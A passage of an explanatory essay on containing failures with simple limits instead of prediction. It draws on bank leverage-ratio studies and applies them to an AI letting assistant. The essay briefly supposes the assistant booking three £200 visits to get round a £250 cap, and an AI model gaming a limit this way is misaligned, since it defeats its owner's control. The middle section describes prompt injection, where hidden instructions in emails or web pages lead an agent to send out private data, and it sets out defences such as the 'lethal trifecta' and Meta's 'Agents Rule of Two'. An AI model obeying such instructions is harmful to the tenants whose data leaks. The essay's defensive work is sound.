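which can never exceed *c*, even if *p* is 1. Distribution shift can raise *p* without changing *c*. If *n* deployments have the same limit, the total harm is at most *n* × *c* even if they all fail on the same night, provided that the harms simply add up. None of this requires an estimate of *p*, but somebody does have to choose *c*, and the limit must go on working when the system it restrains has failed.

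The cut-off that best distinguishes failed banks from survivors can be too low to prevent failure. Haldane and Madouros found that a cut-off of about 4% best separated the two groups, but the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to avoid failure. The planned international minimum was 3%.

Gaming also weakens a measure more as a predictor than as a limit. If every bank keeps its leverage ratio just above the minimum, the ratio no longer distinguishes safe banks from dangerous ones. The banks still have capital to absorb losses, although riskier assets make losses more likely to exhaust it.

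Jordà, Richter, Schularick and Taylor used data on 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013 to study bank capital both as a warning of financial crises and as a buffer against them, and they summarise the results on VoxEU. A country's capital ratio gave almost no warning of a crisis. If anything, crises were more likely after high ratios, perhaps because banks raised capital when they took more risks. But in recessions that came with a financial crisis, income per person after five years was about 5 percentage points higher if the banks had started with above-average capital. Well-capitalised countries may have had other advantages, so capital need not explain the whole difference, but it does seem to have been a valuable buffer.

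A simple limit can also be used alongside a complex model. Aikman and colleagues simulated banks whose models set capital according to recent defaults. After calm years, the models required too little capital. The researchers then added a floor that kept the estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average. With the floor, losses in the simulation no longer exceeded capital except on the riskiest loans, where the number and size of the shortfalls fell by about a third.

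The banking argument about prediction offers little immediate help with AI, because nobody has found a cue that predicts failures in AI deployments as well as the leverage ratio predicted bank failures. The argument for limits is easier to apply to AI. Haldane and Madouros contrast the commandment "Thou shalt not" with "Thou shalt provided the internal model is correct", and a letting agent can follow the first kind of rule without understanding the AI model.

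### Three properties that are dangerous together

In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison proposed that an AI agent should not combine three properties, which he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider could have written, and the ability to send information out. A language model takes in its owner's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An outsider can therefore hide instructions in an email or a web page. If the agent follows them, it can collect private data and send it to the outsider.

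The theft requires all three properties, so removing any one prevents it. An agent with no private data has nothing for an attacker to steal, one that reads only trusted text never sees the hidden instructions, and one that cannot send anything out cannot deliver the data.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, builds on this idea. It says that in any one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

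- It processes inputs that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also includes actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase.

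The Rule of Two counts how many of three properties a system has and sets the cut-off at all three. That would be the least cautious cut-off if the count were used to predict harm. It makes sense here because the attack needs all three properties, and the remedy is to remove one rather than to estimate the danger. Both rules are based on reasoning about how the attack works, not on a count of thefts prevented.

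The letting assistant has all three properties. Anyone can write to it, it can look up tenants' names and addresses, and it sends replies and books contractors. The owner can't stop tenants from writing, but she could ask the supplier to restrict the other two. While the assistant handles a message, the software could let it see only that tenant's record and reply only to the address on file. A stranger posing as a tenant could then no longer get a list of everyone in the building. On a strict reading of Meta's rule, a person would still have to approve the bookings.

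Some attacks are possible even when an agent has only two of the properties. An agent that reads outside messages and can book plumbers, but has no private data, could still be tricked into booking 50 of them. Willison criticised Meta's rule for treating that combination as safe. Meta also warned that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. An assistant could satisfy both rules and still file a gas leak as a boiler complaint, with no attacker involved.

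### Vetoes, caps, stages and a fallback

A veto question rules something out regardless of the other answers. The owner's form could ask, "Can the assistant do anything irreversible without a person's approval?" If the answer is yes, she has to remove that power before going ahead. She might find that the assistant can pay invoices or let a contractor into a flat while the tenant is away.

The limit has to be enforced outside the model. An instruction never to pay invoices works only if the assistant follows it, whereas an assistant with no access to the payment system can't pay one however badly it goes wrong.

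Vetoes on actions do not help when the harm comes from a failure to act. The assistant does nothing irreversible when it files a gas leak as routine, but the gas keeps escaping. A rule that sends every message mentioning gas to a member of staff still relies on predicting how tenants will describe a leak, and it misses leaks they describe in other words. A simple limit would be to put the gas emergency number at the top of every automatic reply, whatever the message is about. Neither the software nor the staff would then have to recognise the emergency, but the tenant would still have to recognise it, read the reply and call.

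The owner can also limit how long a mistake lasts. If an employee reads the previous day's messages every morning, a misfiled report should wait no more than about a day. Reading 100 messages at 20 seconds each takes about 33 minutes. A day is too long to wait for a gas leak but acceptable for many leaking pipes. A tired reader will also miss some reports.

Spending caps are easier to enforce. Suppose the booking system refuses any job above £250 and stops at £1,000 a day. If a fault made the assistant book a contractor for every message, it could spend £25,000 a day under the per-job cap alone. With the daily cap, the fault would cost at most £3,000 if nobody noticed it over a three-day weekend. If it hit 100 agencies with the same caps, they would lose at most £100,000 a day between them.

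A staged rollout limits how many people a new fault can reach. The owner could start with a tenth of her tenants, who together send about ten messages a day. She would learn little about rare errors in a month, but she would catch any obvious fault before it reached the other 90%.

Releasing updates in stages matters more for suppliers. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers because so many received it within 78 minutes. Sending it to a small group first would have revealed the problem. Faults that don't cause an obvious failure take longer to detect. Suppose the letting assistant's supplier sends an update to five of its 100 agencies for a week, and each gets one gas report a day. If the update misfiles 5% of gas reports, there is an 83% chance of at least one error among the 35 reports. If it misfiles the usual 1%, the chance is 30%. One error is therefore a reason to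 test further, but it will only be found if somebody checks how the reports were filed.

The last limit is a manual fallback, which caps how long tenants go without service. At five minutes per message, one person could handle a day's messages by hand in just over eight hours, about a full working day. The staff also need a list of contractors' phone numbers that they can open when the supplier's software is down. A fallback that is written on the form but never tested may not work, so the owner should switch the assistant off for an afternoon every few months to check whether her staff can cope.

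At the letting agency, these limits would contain the three types of failure as follows:

| Limit | Distribution shift | Rare catastrophic error | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted data and recipients | Works even if attackers change their methods | Prevents a mass leak of tenants' data, but not a misfiled gas leak | Stops one attack from emptying every agency's records |
| Veto on irreversible actions | Works for new kinds of message | Contains wrong actions, but not failures to act | Works at every agency that enforces it |
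| Emergency number in every reply | Works for new kinds of message | Reduces the danger if the tenant calls | Works even if all the assistants misfile reports |
| Spending caps | Contain the cost | Contain only financial harm | Contain the total cost |
| Staged rollout | Contains changes that arrive with an update | Helps little | Contains a faulty update, but not a shared trigger such as a frost |
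| Manual fallback | Helps once somebody notices | Helps little | Contains an outage if the agencies don't share one fallback |

None of the limits fully contains the harm from the misfiled gas leak report. They reduce the need for testing, but the owner still needs to know how the assistant handles gas reports.

### What limits cost

A limit can block harmless actions as well as dangerous ones. In January the agency may get ten urgent heating reports in a day. At £200 a job, the repairs would cost £2,000, twice the daily cap. If the system stops booking at the cap, five tenants will go without heating. It should instead call a person who can authorise more spending.

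Schaltegger and colleagues point out that enough computer security rules could in theory stop almost every attack, but would probably cost more than the attacks do. To decide whether a costly limit is worthwhile, the owner has to estimate how likely the failure is, which limits were supposed to make unnecessary. At £15 an hour, reading the messages every morning costs about £3,000 a year. Suppose that it would prevent half of all deaths from misfiled gas leaks, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. With the earlier figure of one chance in 270 a year, the reading is worth about £3,700, slightly more than it costs. If the true chance is a tenth of that, the reading is worth only £370 on these grounds, and she has no way to tell which figure is right. Including the emergency number costs almost nothing, so it is worthwhile even though she doesn't know the true chance.

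People will also find ways around limits, as the banks did. An assistant that can't book a £600 job might book three £200 visits instead, and a member of staff who has to approve 100 replies a day may stop reading them. The daily cap restricts the split bookings, which is a reason to have more than one limit. Buckmann and colleagues found that combining measures also helped with banks. To catch 85% of the failures, a rule based only on the leverage ratio needed a cut-off of 5%. A rule that flagged a bank for falling short on any of three measures could set the leverage cut-off at 4.15%, with lower cut-offs for the other two as well. At hit rates above 80%, the three measures together also raised fewer false alarms than any one alone. The owner might do better with several moderate limits than with one very tight one.

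Exceptions can weaken a limit too. The Volcker rule was meant as a simple prohibition on American banks trading on their own account, but Haldane and Madouros point out that its consultation document had 298 pages. If the agency's daily cap doesn't apply to emergencies, old customers or favourite contractors, the owner can no longer use it to work out the most she can lose.

Limits also go out of date, so they need expiry dates as much as approvals do. If the price of an ordinary boiler repair rises from £230 to £260, a £250 cap starts to block routine work. A new feature that lets the assistant send photos to outside companies would undo the restriction on recipients.

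Removing an old limit is also risky. Casellina, Castren and colleagues (2026) compare bank regulation to a complex machine and argue that reformers need to map how the parts interact before removing any, to see which are redundant and which are "load-bearing". In 2025, American regulators proposed loosening a leverage rule for the largest banks, arguing that the risk-weighted rules would still restrain their parent companies. The blog Money and Banking objected that the banks would probably rearrange their assets until the leverage limit was again the one that constrained them.

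The owner could make the same mistake by deciding that she doesn't need her daily cap, since every job already has a £250 limit and the assistant has gone a year without spending more than £700 in a day. Without the cap, the most she could lose in a day would rise from £1,000 to £25,000.
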